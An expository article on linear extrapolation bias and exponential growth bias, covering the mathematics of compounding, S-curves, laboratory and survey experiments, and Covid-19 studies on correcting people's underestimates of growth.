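# Linear extrapolation bias in forecasts of compounding technological improvement

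## Growth by fixed amounts and growth by percentages

Linear extrapolation bias is the habit of adding the same recent increase for each future period when forecasting a quantity that grows by a percentage. Savings at compound interest grow by a percentage, as do epidemics in their first weeks and, for long stretches, technologies such as solar power and computer chips. A forecaster who assumes fixed increases for these will guess too low, and the shortfall widens every year. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured a broader tendency to underestimate compound growth, called exponential growth bias. Linear extrapolation is one form of it.

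A low forecast does not prove that the forecaster extrapolated linearly. They may have compounded correctly but used too small a percentage or an outdated starting figure. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by projecting compound growth past the point where it slows.

### The two formulas

A quantity grows linearly when it increases by the same amount in each period. If it starts at x₀ and gains an amount a every year, it reaches x₀ + at after t years. A quantity grows exponentially, or compounds, when it increases by the same percentage in each period. If it starts at x₀ and grows at a yearly rate r, it reaches x₀(1 + r)ᵗ after t years. Each year's increase is larger than the last because the percentage applies to a larger base.

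A quantity that stands at 100 and grows 40% a year stood at 71.4 a year ago, so it gained 28.6 over the past year. It will gain 40 next year, 56 the year after that, and 826 in the tenth year.

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate r has a constant doubling time t. Solving (1 + r)ᵗ = 2 gives t = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), which is 2.06 years at 40% a year. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage, which works well for small rates (35 years at 2%) but poorly for large ones (1.75 years at 40%).

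Charts of compound growth often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so 100 is as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 10,000. The logarithm of x₀(1 + r)ᵗ is log x₀ + t·log(1 + r), which rises by the same amount each year, so compound growth appears as a straight line. The phrase "straight-line forecast" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean a linear extrapolation drawn on an ordinary chart or a compound one drawn on a logarithmic chart.

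### Short spans and long ones

Four projections of the example quantity run as follows.

| Method | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding at 40% (correct) | 140 | 196 | 538 | 2,893 |
| Adding 40 a year (40% of the starting level) | 140 | 180 | 300 | 500 |
| Repeating last year's gain of 28.6 | 129 | 157 | 243 | 386 |
| Compounding at 20% | 120 | 144 | 249 | 619 |

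If a quantity starts at 100 and grows 40% a year, a forecaster who adds 40 each year will be only 8% too low after two years. After ten years, the forecast will be about a sixth of the true value. It leaves out the growth on earlier growth, which is 16 in the second year (40% of the 40 gained in the first) and makes up about five-sixths of the total by the tenth.

How long a straight line remains a usable approximation of compound growth depends on the growth rate. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, give a formula for the gap between the two. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows continuously at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years, while a line with the same starting point and initial slope reaches 1 + gt. The gap is therefore e^(gt) − 1 − gt, which depends only on the product of rate and time. It is 2% of the starting level when gt is 0.2 and 72% when gt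 is 1. A quantity growing 2% a year reaches these gaps after about ten and fifty years, and one growing 40% a year (a continuous rate of 0.336) reaches them after about seven months and three years.

Linear extrapolation is a reasonable habit for slow processes. It also implies that percentage growth will fall each year, because the same amount is added to a growing base. Few of its users would defend that forecast if they saw it written down. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 40 a year grows by 40% in the first year and by under 9% in the tenth.

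### Errors that look alike

The last three rows of the table show three different mistakes: repeating the last increase, applying the percentage to the starting level only, and compounding at too low a rate. It can be hard to tell from a single published number which mistake a forecaster made. Five years out, repeating last year's gain gives 243 and compounding at half the true rate gives 249, so a forecast of about 245 could equally have come from either. The remedies differ, because a forecaster who repeats last year's gain needs to learn about compounding, while one who compounds too slowly needs a better estimate of the rate.

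A forecast for several dates gives much more evidence of which mistake the forecaster made. A forecaster who repeats the last increase adds the same amount every year and is already too low after one year. One who applies the percentage to the starting level also adds equal amounts, but gets the first year exactly right. The two mistakes hardly differ at low rates (at 2% a year the steps are 1.96 and 2), but at 40% the steps differ by a factor of 1.4. If the forecaster compounds too slowly, the steps grow by a constant ratio that is smaller than the true one. On a logarithmic scale, that forecast is a straight line with too shallow a slope, while the two linear forecasts curve towards the horizontal. A forecaster who compounds at the correct 40% but uses last year's 71.4 as today's level is 29% too low at every date, which gives a line parallel to the true one on the same scale.

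People may neglect compounding only partly. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the economists Levy and Tasoff write the correct value of one unit of money as the product of (1 + i) over all periods, where i is each period's interest rate. A person who ignores compounding sees the value as 1 plus the sum of the rates. Between these they place people who compound a fraction α of the interest and treat the rest as simple interest. With α at one half, such a person would expect the example quantity to reach 140 after one year, which is correct, then 349 after five and 819 after ten. Over long horizons, the forecast's growth rate approaches 20% a year instead of 40%. Partial neglect of compounding then looks like a rate set too low, and only the early years distinguish the two. This makes the one-period answer a useful check. Three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's US sample got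 it exactly right, though about a third neglected compounding altogether over longer spans.

### Telling the two kinds apart in data

Before faulting a forecaster for extrapolating linearly, one has to know that the quantity was compounding. The California Department of Education's *F-LE.1.a (Mathematics)* states that linear functions grow by equal differences over equal intervals, and exponential functions by equal factors. The basic check is therefore to calculate the difference and the ratio between each pair of consecutive figures and see which stays constant.

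Illustrative Mathematics' *U.S. Population 1790-1860*, a classroom exercise, applies this to census figures. The population rose from 3.9 million to 31.4 million over seven decades. The increase per decade grew from 1.4 million to 8.3 million, but each census count was between 1.33 and 1.46 times the previous one, so growth was close to compound, at roughly 35% a decade.

Data from the same country over a short span don't clearly distinguish linear from exponential growth. In Illustrative Mathematics' *US Population 1982-1988*, the yearly increases all lie between 2.0 and 2.2 million, which looks linear, but the yearly ratios are also nearly constant, at about 1.009. With growth of 0.9% a year over six years, rate times time is only 0.05, so the line and the curve differ by about a third of a million people in a population of 240 million. Extending the line gives 253 million for 1992, when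 the actual population was about 255 million, and about 295 million for 2012, when it was 312 million.

Less than half of the 2012 shortfall comes from failing to compound, although the exercise attributes the shortfall to the straight line. Compounding at the 1982–88 rate gives only 253.4 million for 1992 and 303 million for 2012, which are still too low. The rest arose because the population grew faster than it had in the 1980s.

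Measurement error makes it even harder to tell the two kinds of growth apart in a short series. The example quantity stood at 51 two years ago, 71.4 last year and 100 now. If someone had measured the middle figure 6% too high, the three points would lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues calculate that with growth of 2% a year and random errors of 1% of the starting level, the two forecasts take about ten years to differ by two standard errors.

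There is also a prior question of why a technology should compound in the first place. It does so when each improvement applies to everything gained before it. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes to run, and two separate changes each halve the running time. The second change works on the 50 minutes that the first one left, and the program ends up four times as fast. A change that removes a fixed five-minute loading step saves five minutes, whatever came before. Growth theory has the same fork. As Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, points out, models of economic growth yield exponential progress because they assume that ideas multiply, for example that the number of possible new products is proportional to the number already in existence. (If an improvement also makes later ones arrive faster, there is feedback on the growth rate, and the curve can steepen even on a logarithmic scale.)

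Philippon thinks the assumption that growth compounds fails for total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain and that economists often use as a stand-in for technology. With US productivity set at 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5% growth at the start and about 1% sixty years later. A compounding model estimated on data from 1947–83 overestimates productivity in the decades that followed, while a linear one tracks it well.

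Philippon ran the forecasting test on 5,000 simulated 73-year histories in which growth was truly exponential, averaging 1.36% a year with realistic noise. The linear model still forecast slightly better in a quarter of them, but it won by as much as in the real data in only about 2%. The essay *Report likelihood ratios*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, attributes the linear model's advantage to a fall in the volatility of percentage growth in US productivity since 1954, which a linear model absorbs automatically. On the essay's figures, the data favour the linear model by about 50 to 1 before allowing for the falling volatility and by 1.56 to 1 afterwards. Long-run British data in the same essay favour compound growth. Jones and colleagues, with a fuller statistical treatment, still firmly favour the linear model. At growth of one or two per cent a year, more than a century of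 data has not settled which model is right, and a quantity's connection to technology is not enough reason to assume that it compounds.

### S-curves

Nothing physical compounds for ever. The end of growth is usually modelled with an S-curve, also called a logistic curve or sigmoid, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives its standard form as dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the quantity, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, which is exponential growth. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Yearly gains rise until y reaches half the ceiling, the curve's turning point, and then fall.

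Early data therefore provide a good deal of information about the rate but almost none about the ceiling. Suppose the example quantity is on an S-curve with an initial rate equivalent to 40% a year. In ten years it will reach about 2,260 if the ceiling is 10,000, about 1,210 if the ceiling is 2,000, and 2,893 if there is no ceiling. Last year's level would have been 71.6, 72.5 or 71.4 respectively, and few measurements of a young technology are precise enough to distinguish them.

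Better measurement does not always help, either. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Even infinitely many perfect observations from the exponential phase would not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. A forecaster who picks the standard logistic formula because it can be fitted to the data gets a definite estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes from the assumed formula.

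Fitting software also introduces a bias toward low ceilings. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. The review recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts a similar error in forecasts of world population. Raymond Pearl and others predicted one limit after another in the twentieth century, and the population passed each of them without pause.

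US population data can lead to both mistakes. Illustrative Mathematics' *Logistic Growth Model, Explicit Version* compares an S-curve with a ceiling of 200 million to the censuses from 1790 to 1940. The curve fits very well, reaching 100 million in 1916, one year after the country did. But it gives just under 190 million for 2010, when the actual population was 309 million. In 1940, Pearl and two colleagues had put the ceiling at about 180 million, though Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940* notes that they were too cautious to offer a figure even for 1950. Compounding the growth ratios from 1790–1860, which looked steady, produces the opposite error. Continued from 1860, they give 107 million people for 1900, but the country did not reach 100 million until 1915.

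## Laboratory experiments on how people project growth

In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask people to continue a series that compounds exactly, then compare their answers with the correct value. This isn't possible with census figures, because nobody knows for certain what rule they follow. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran such an experiment in 1975, and most research on exponential growth bias builds on it.

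### The pollution question

Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a yearly index of pollution in the upper air, which read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years after the last reading. The figures are successive powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers, so the index grows by about 172% a year and would reach 22,026 if that growth continued. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants answered below half of the correct value and two-thirds below a tenth of it. For this series, those thresholds are 11,013 and 2,203.

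Adding the last increase, 93, every year gives 613, which is under 3% of the correct value. Many of the answers could therefore have come from linear extrapolation, but other rules also give less than a tenth of the correct value. A quadratic curve, whose yearly increases grow by a fixed amount, reaches only 1,483 if it runs through the last three readings. The percentages show that people greatly underestimated the growth, but not how they arrived at their answers.

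Wagenaar and Sagaria also had some people project the series one year at a time. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, by Wagenaar and Timmers, reports that these people multiplied by the same factor at every step, but that the factor was too small. Someone extrapolating linearly, by adding 93 each year, would multiply by 1.63 in the first year and by only 1.18 in the fifth. Wagenaar and Timmers therefore concluded that people apply the right rule with the wrong growth rate. On this account, people underestimate the growth rate but do not extrapolate linearly.

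Two other psychologists, Jones and Gideon Keren, disagreed about how people extend a growing series, though neither disputed that people underestimate its growth. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people continue the series as a polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as a quadratic) and that this accounts better for Keren's 1983 data. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, rejected the argument but granted that the mental steps behind the underestimate were unclear.

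### Falling series and extra data points

Many growing quantities have a shrinking counterpart. As a population grows, the land per person shrinks, and as prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar asked whether people judge the shrinking quantity more accurately. In reverse, the pollution figures fall from 22,026 through 8,103, 2,981 and 1,097 to 403, and the best prediction for five years later is 3.

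Thirty-five students in Utrecht had 30 seconds for each of 21 falling series of this kind. Some predicted the value in 1980, and the most accurate quarter of them got it right. The formula that Timmers and Wagenaar fitted to the answers implies that a typical student would have continued the series above to about 10, which is about four times too high. Two-thirds of people had missed the rising version by a factor of more than ten. Other students named the year when a series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and even the weaker students in this group came within about two years of it.

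Timmers and Wagenaar took these results as evidence against linear extrapolation. A line through 1,097 and 403 drops by 694 a year and is below zero a year later, so someone extrapolating linearly should predict too steep a fall, but the students mostly predicted too gentle a one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in 20 of the 21 series a line through the last two readings falls below zero within five years, and a student who began to follow it would notice that the answer was impossible. In the remaining series, which fell by about 10% a year, the fitted formula puts the typical answer at 50% of the last reading, compared with 47% for the line and 61% for the correct answer. People may therefore have stayed quite close to linear extrapolation when it produced a possible answer.

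In a second experiment, 27 students looked at pairs of curves on a graph, one that steepened and one that flattened, and judged which would reach the edge first. Although both would reach it at the same point, the students chose the flattening curve 67% of the time. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for nearly straight ones. Timmers and Wagenaar acknowledged that linear extrapolation would produce this pattern.

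Showing people more figures from a growth series made their projections worse in an experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden a series that rose from 3 to 148, shown as three figures (3, 20, 148), five or seven, and three steeper series divided in the same way. Where the figures covered five years, students who saw three figures made projections about three times as high as those of students who saw seven.

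This result counts against the simplest form of linear extrapolation, in which people repeat the latest increase. That increase is 64 a year with three figures, 93 with five and 108 with seven, so people who repeated it would have given higher answers when shown more figures. The result also counts against polynomial extrapolation, because the simplest polynomial through the points reaches 737 with three figures, 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven, at a date when the exponential is about 8,100. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people form an impression of growth from the first few differences, which are smaller when the figures are closer together.

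The answers were close in size to linear projections, though. The fitted formula implies that students who saw five figures multiplied the last one by 2.9 for the gentlest series and by 3.5 for the steepest. The correct multiples, over the four further steps that Wagenaar and Timmers assume, run from 55 to about 600. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that the students were almost blind to the growth rate. But linear extrapolation also gives answers that vary little with the rate. When a quantity triples or quintuples every year, most of its current value was added in the last year, so adding that increase four more times gives a multiple of between 3.5 and 4.2.

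People also underestimate growth when it is not presented as numbers. In three experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers used duckweed spreading over a pond as the growing quantity. People underestimated its spread, and more observations again made their projections worse.

### Formulas for the mistaken belief

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, people project a quantity that grows by a factor of eᵇ a year as if the factor were k·e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent that they take into account and k reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. For most people, β was about 0.2 when the series was shown as numbers and 0.04 when it was shown as a graph. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman later extended this approach to loans and savings with regular payments.

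Levy and Tasoff's alternative mixes compound and simple interest. At a constant rate i, a person who compounds a fraction α of the interest expects one unit to become (1 + αi)ᵗ + t(1 − α)i after t periods. In their US sample, the median α was 0.53. The table applies both formulas to the pollution index, starting from 148, with k set to 1.

| Rule | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 403 | 1,097 | 22,026 |
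| Repeating the last increase of 93 | 241 | 334 | 613 |
| Shrunken exponent, β = 0.2 | 181 | 221 | 403 |
| Mix, α = 0 (simple interest only) | 403 | 658 | 1,423 |
| Mix, α = 0.53 | 403 | 782 | 4,379 |

The shrunken exponent gives a wrong answer after a single year, before any compounding occurs, yet most people get that year right when they know the interest rate. The mix instead understates people's errors. Even with no compounding it gives 1,423, far above the Leiden students' typical answers to such series.

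Parameter values estimated from one task can fit another poorly, as a savings question shows. At 10% a period, $100 grows to $673 after 20 periods. The mix with α at 0.53 gives $375. The shrunken exponent with β at 0.2 gives $146, less than half of the $300 that simple interest would produce, and β would have to be about 0.7 to match the mix. The share of growth that people take into account evidently depends on the task. The savings question states the rate, whereas in the pollution question people had to work it out from the figures before they could compound it.

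The formulas predict different answers to some questions. Suppose an asset gains 60% in odd periods and nothing in even ones. The equivalent constant return is 26.5% a period, but a person who ignores compounding would answer 30%, the simple average. Levy and Tasoff found that people's answers lean towards the average, which their formula predicts and the shrunken exponent does not. They also found that people underestimate the value of an asset that loses a fixed percentage each period, as linear thinking implies and as the slowest of the Utrecht series suggests.

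Neither formula need describe how people reason. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) distinguishes accounts of reasoning from "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict beliefs or behaviour. A formula can predict answers well enough to be useful in economics without showing whether the person extended a straight line, misjudged a rate or just felt that the number should be fairly large. The paper also looks at stating growth as a doubling time instead of a rate.

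### Whether people think linearly

*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* adopts Stango and Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The best evidence against taking "linearize" literally comes from *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 people extended scatterplots of linear and exponential trends. The researchers varied the noise and the scale of the vertical axis, and people answered either by pointing or by giving a number.

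People extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated the noisy exponential trends, however they gave their answers. The researchers reproduced these errors with a model observer that processes the data well but occasionally misclassifies a noisy exponential as a quadratic. The underestimate was smaller when the curve had no noise, when the scale was logarithmic, or when people knew more mathematics.

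A quadratic forecast curves upward but is still too low. In the earlier example of a quantity that stands at 100 and grows 40% a year, a quadratic through the last three yearly values reaches 365 after five years, compared with 243 for the line and a true value of 538. After ten years it reaches 835, less than a third of the true value. Since people make the mistake only some of the time, their average error should be smaller than the quadratic's.

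Only some people think linearly, and only on some tasks. The third of Levy and Tasoff's sample who neglected compounding altogether were given a rate and could use the familiar calculation for simple interest. People looking at a graph see that the trend bends upwards but underestimate how sharply it will keep bending. A forecaster with a few noisy years of data is more like the people looking at a graph, so a forecast can curve upwards and still be too low because of the bias.

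### Hamann's critique

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, the legal scholar Hanjo Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and points out that researchers nevertheless cite it more and more. The article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* during the coronavirus pandemic, when the bias seemed to explain much public behaviour. Hamann argues that flawed research can become "self-fulfilling at last", meaning that its conclusion can turn out to fit events even though the study never justified it. Even the most widely accepted evidence therefore needs checking before policymakers rely on it. Hamann also stresses that exponential extrapolation is itself fraught.

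The pollution question supports that last point. Its "correct" answer assumes that the index grows exponentially, which five rounded readings are not enough to establish. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five and reaches 4,353 at the date in question. Anyone who gave that answer would have been counted among the 90% who answered below half the "correct" value. A lower figure is also more plausible, because the "correct" answer of 22,026 requires pollution to multiply more than 7,000-fold in nine years. Someone who sensibly expected the growth to slow would therefore have scored badly.

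The follow-up experiments addressed the second problem in their instructions. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen if nothing stopped the trend, and Wagenaar and Timmers told students to assume that the process would continue unchecked. But these studies share an author and a basic design with the original, so a fair test of Hamann's criticism should exclude them too.

In later experiments, researchers stated the growth rate, so each question had only one correct answer. Levy and Tasoff paid their 569 US participants for accuracy, gave them a week and let them use any help. The most common answer was exactly right, but on questions where ignoring compounding leads to a low answer, the median answer was about 30% too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested 76 German business students who had studied compound interest the year before.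 Without a calculator, their median estimate of a future value was 54% too low.

Both studies also included questions that people who neglect compounding should answer too high, such as how much money must be invested today to reach a given sum. The German students' median answer to backward-looking questions was 41% too high. In the US sample, the average error on the corresponding questions was also upward, though the median error was zero. This rules out the idea that people merely shy away from large numbers, which would have made them answer too low throughout.

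*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which people estimated case numbers for five days that had already passed, so an expectation that growth would slow could not explain low estimates. Their average estimates lay close to a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth therefore does not depend on the 1975 study. The size of the error in that study does not generalize, largely because its pollution index grows so steeply. A person who ignores compounding altogether will be 94% too low on an index that multiplies 148-fold in five years, but 55% too low on money that earns 10% for 20 periods. A technology that grows 40% a year multiplies 5.4-fold in five years, which is much closer to the savings question. Quoting "90% of people answered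 below half" would therefore exaggerate how badly people forecast technology.

### Savings and debt

Stango and Zinman looked for the bias outside the laboratory, using a question about loan interest in the 1977 and 1983 US Surveys of Consumer Finances. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, households with larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their wealth in shares, saved less and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, as Stango and Zinman's model predicted.

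A single unpaid question measures the bias only roughly, because the answer depends partly on what the respondent believes about typical interest rates and takes several steps of arithmetic. Levy and Tasoff measured the bias directly with ten paid questions and matched 296 of their participants to records of their finances. With income, age and education held constant, full accuracy about compounding was associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets than complete neglect of it. Accuracy was unrelated to education or age.

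These are correlations, and people who handle money well may differ in other ways. A change in enforcement gives stronger evidence of a causal link. Stango and Zinman found that before lenders had to disclose annual percentage rates, people with larger errors paid higher rates on their personal loans. Where the government enforced disclosure, the gap in rates between the most and least biased borrowers narrowed. Lenders had apparently been charging more to customers who could not work out the true cost.

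Expensive short-term credit magnifies the mistake because interest compounds so often. At 1% a day, a debt grows to almost 38 times the original sum in a year, while simple interest would take it to only 4.65 times. Levy and Tasoff calculate that even a person with an α of 0.9 would underestimate the yearly equivalent of such a loan by 30%. The same person would make an error of only 5% on savings that earn 5% a period for 20 periods.

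### Whether people know that they err

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested whether people are aware enough of their errors in judging compound growth to pay someone else to do the calculations. Students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered 32 questions about growing assets and were paid up to $25 for the accuracy of their answer to one question, chosen at random. Before giving their final answers, they stated how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question.

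Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average. The correct answer guaranteed $25, so it was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident. Those who neglected compounding most were also the most overconfident, so the students who would have gained most from advice were the least willing to pay for it.

The students also stated how much they would pay to use a spreadsheet. The group that received one offered about $4.59 on average but earned only 14 cents more than the group without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On nearly half of the questions, students valued the spreadsheet exactly as highly as the correct answer, because they expected to use it perfectly.

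Cordes and colleagues also found that their students were strongly overconfident. After each estimate, the students stated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct value. The stated probabilities averaged 37%, but only 7.9% of the estimates were that close.

The students then answered the same questions with a pocket calculator. On the simplest ones, such as the future value of an investment, the share of answers within 10% rose from 11% to 89%. On the hardest, about regular payments into a savings plan, it rose only from 2% to 10%. A calculator removes arithmetic errors, and most of these students knew the formula for a single investment but not for a savings plan. The Claremont students faced a mixture of question types and had no chance to practise on the spreadsheet, which may explain why it helped them so little.

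Graphs don't necessarily help. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 members of their US sample an interactive chart that showed how $100 would grow at the relevant rates, but their answers were no better than those of the 384 who had no chart. The 6% of the sample who reported using an online calculator did much better, with an average α of 0.84, but people who look for a calculator may be better at such questions anyway.

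Professional forecasters have spreadsheets and know the compound growth formula, so they are in the same position as the German students who had calculators for the simplest questions. The mistakes a spreadsheet doesn't prevent are in setting up the problem, and people are poor at noticing them. The German students would have paid €8.27 for the calculator on the simplest questions, almost exactly what it was worth to them. They would have paid €8.65 for it on the savings plan questions, where it was worth €1.62. With the calculator, they were still 59% confident of their savings plan answers.

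## Epidemic experiments of 2020 on correcting the error

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups of researchers tested ways to make people's projections of exponential growth more accurate. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the news media were explaining exponential growth and people had a strong reason to understand it. The researchers varied how they described the growth, what they asked people to estimate and how they presented the data.

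### Growth rates and doubling times

In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students in Switzerland about a country with 974 infections. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, an equivalent rate. Both groups estimated without a calculator how many infections there would be after 30 days. They also answered a question about a slower outbreak. Students of mathematics, physics and similar subjects did not take part.

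| Description of growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

The students who read a daily percentage answered much as if growth did not compound. Adding 26% of 974 every day gives about 8,600 after 30 days, which is fairly close to the students' answer of 15,000, given that the correct answer is a million. The same method gives 3,600 for the slower outbreak. The students' median answer for the fast outbreak was three times their median for the slow one. That ratio would be 2.4 without compounding and 77 with it.

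A doubling time lets people solve the problem by counting doublings. The fast outbreak doubles ten times in 30 days, and rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives the median answer of 256,000. That answer is two doublings short, which makes it about four times too low, whereas the median answer in the other group was 67 times too low.

Most of the students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. When Schonger and Sele asked how other participants had answered the question about the fast outbreak, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling group said that the others had answered too low. Since 90% of the percentage group had answered too low themselves, at least 73% of that group must have made the same error they expected from others.

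### Fitting the belief formulas

The same students answered at two growth rates, so their median answers can test the formulas that describe mistaken beliefs. If a formula describes a stable habit, one parameter value should fit both medians. The table includes the shrunken exponent (with k set to 1) and Levy and Tasoff's mix of compound and simple interest. It also includes a simpler version of the mix that Schonger and Sele use, a weighted average of the correct answer (with weight α) and the simple-interest answer.

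| Formula | Value that fits 26% a day | Value that fits 9% a day | Answer at 26% if the 9% value held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken exponent, β | 0.39 | 0.63 | 78,000 |
| Levy and Tasoff's mix, α | 0.31 | 0.51 | 43,000 |
| Weighted average, α | 0.006 | 0.15 | 157,000 |

No single parameter value fits both medians under any of the three formulas. People take less of the compounding into account when growth is faster, so a parameter estimated at a moderate growth rate overstates their accuracy at a high one. Levy and Tasoff's median α of 0.53, from financial questions, is close to the value for 9% growth but well above the value for 26%.

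The shrunken exponent fits both medians if k is allowed to vary, with β at 0.25 and a multiplier of 2.7 over the whole period, but two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two medians. In Schonger and Sele's version, the multiplier applies to the starting value, so the fit also implies that students thought the outbreak began with 2,600 cases, when they had just read that it began with 974.

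The wording changes β as much as the growth rate does. In the doubling group, β would have to be 0.80 for the fast outbreak and 1.05 for the slow one, where the median answer was slightly too high.

### Asking for a date

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) covers two further groups, which bring the total to 459 students. These groups read about the same outbreaks but estimated how long it would take to reach a million infections. For the fast outbreak, the median answer in both groups was the correct one, 30 days. Adding 253 cases a day would have given almost 11 years, so the typical student was not extrapolating linearly.

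The same error looks smaller in an estimate of a date than in an estimate of cases. If cases double every three days and a person misses two doublings, their estimate of cases is four times too low, but their estimate of the date is only six days late. Schonger and Sele therefore compared the share of people who underestimated growth, which for a date means answering too late. When growth was given as a daily percentage, that share was 90% when the students estimated cases and 42% when they estimated time. When growth was given as a doubling time, the share fell from 67% to 21%.

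Some students may have answered "a month" because it was a natural guess. The slower outbreak takes about 80 days to reach a million, which is harder to guess by luck, and the question about time helped less in that case. The share who underestimated growth fell from 65% to 54% when growth was given as a percentage, and from 41% to 28% when it was given as a doubling time.

### Judging a change in the growth rate

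Schonger and Sele also asked students how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 when growth was given as percentages and 82,000 when it was given as doubling times. Even with doubling times, 87% of students answered too low.

The number of infections avoided is the difference between the fast outbreak and the slow one, both of which the students also estimated. Many students gave a smaller number than their own estimates implied. When the question about the measures came first, the typical answer, estimated by regression, was 37% of the implied difference in the percentage group and 14% in the doubling group. When students estimated the two outbreaks first, it was 69% and 81%, respectively. Projecting both outcomes first therefore helps people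 judge how much a change in the growth rate matters.

### Warnings and intermediate steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, by Lammers, Crusius and Gast, also reports two experiments on correcting the error. In the first, some participants read a three-sentence warning before estimating US case numbers for the past week. The warning said that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases were doubling every three days. It made the estimates more accurate but did not remove the error. The doubling time may have helped more than being told about the bias, since most of the Swiss students knew about the bias and still made the mistake.

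In the second experiment, all participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then projected the number 15 days ahead. Some first estimated the number on four intermediate dates, three days apart. This group's final estimates were on average 173% higher than those of participants who made only the 15-day projection, and this group also supported social distancing more strongly.

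Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with 124 students in Germany and found a difference of 142%. They also reanalysed the American data and suspected that 10–15% of participants had answered carelessly, because many gave implausibly high numbers at the first step. Careless high answers raise the average just as more accurate compounding does, so the 173% probably overstates the benefit of working in steps.

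The German data did not show this pattern, but in that experiment the group that worked in steps also received a hint. Both groups read that cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, but only the group that worked in steps read that the easiest method was to keep doubling. Jäckle and Ettensperger acknowledge that this hint may have revealed that the growth was exponential.

### Numbers or graphs

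Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, tested whether people predict better from numbers or from a graph. They gave 334 online participants three weekly case counts from a real but unnamed country and paid them for accurate predictions of the next two weeks. In data from the early phase of outbreaks, the actual counts for those two weeks averaged 1,540 and 9,189, while the median predictions were 521 and 1,081.

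Participants who saw a graph missed about 48% of the subsequent growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and those who saw numbers missed about 37%. These shares equal 1 − β in the shrunken exponent. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had also done worse with graphs. In Banerjee and colleagues' early-phase data, people expected growth to speed up, but by far too little. The median prediction rose about twice as much in the second week as in the first, whereas actual cases rose about six times as much.

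Living through more of the epidemic did not reduce participants' errors. Those from countries with at least 1,000 cases made larger errors than those from countries with fewer than 100, and Banerjee and colleagues could not explain why.

### Logarithmic charts

People extend straight lines well, and compound growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so using one might remove the error. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues tested this in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021). They showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of hypothetical outbreaks and asked them to estimate the cases on day 30. Average daily growth ranged from 31% to 38%, and each outbreak slowed gradually.

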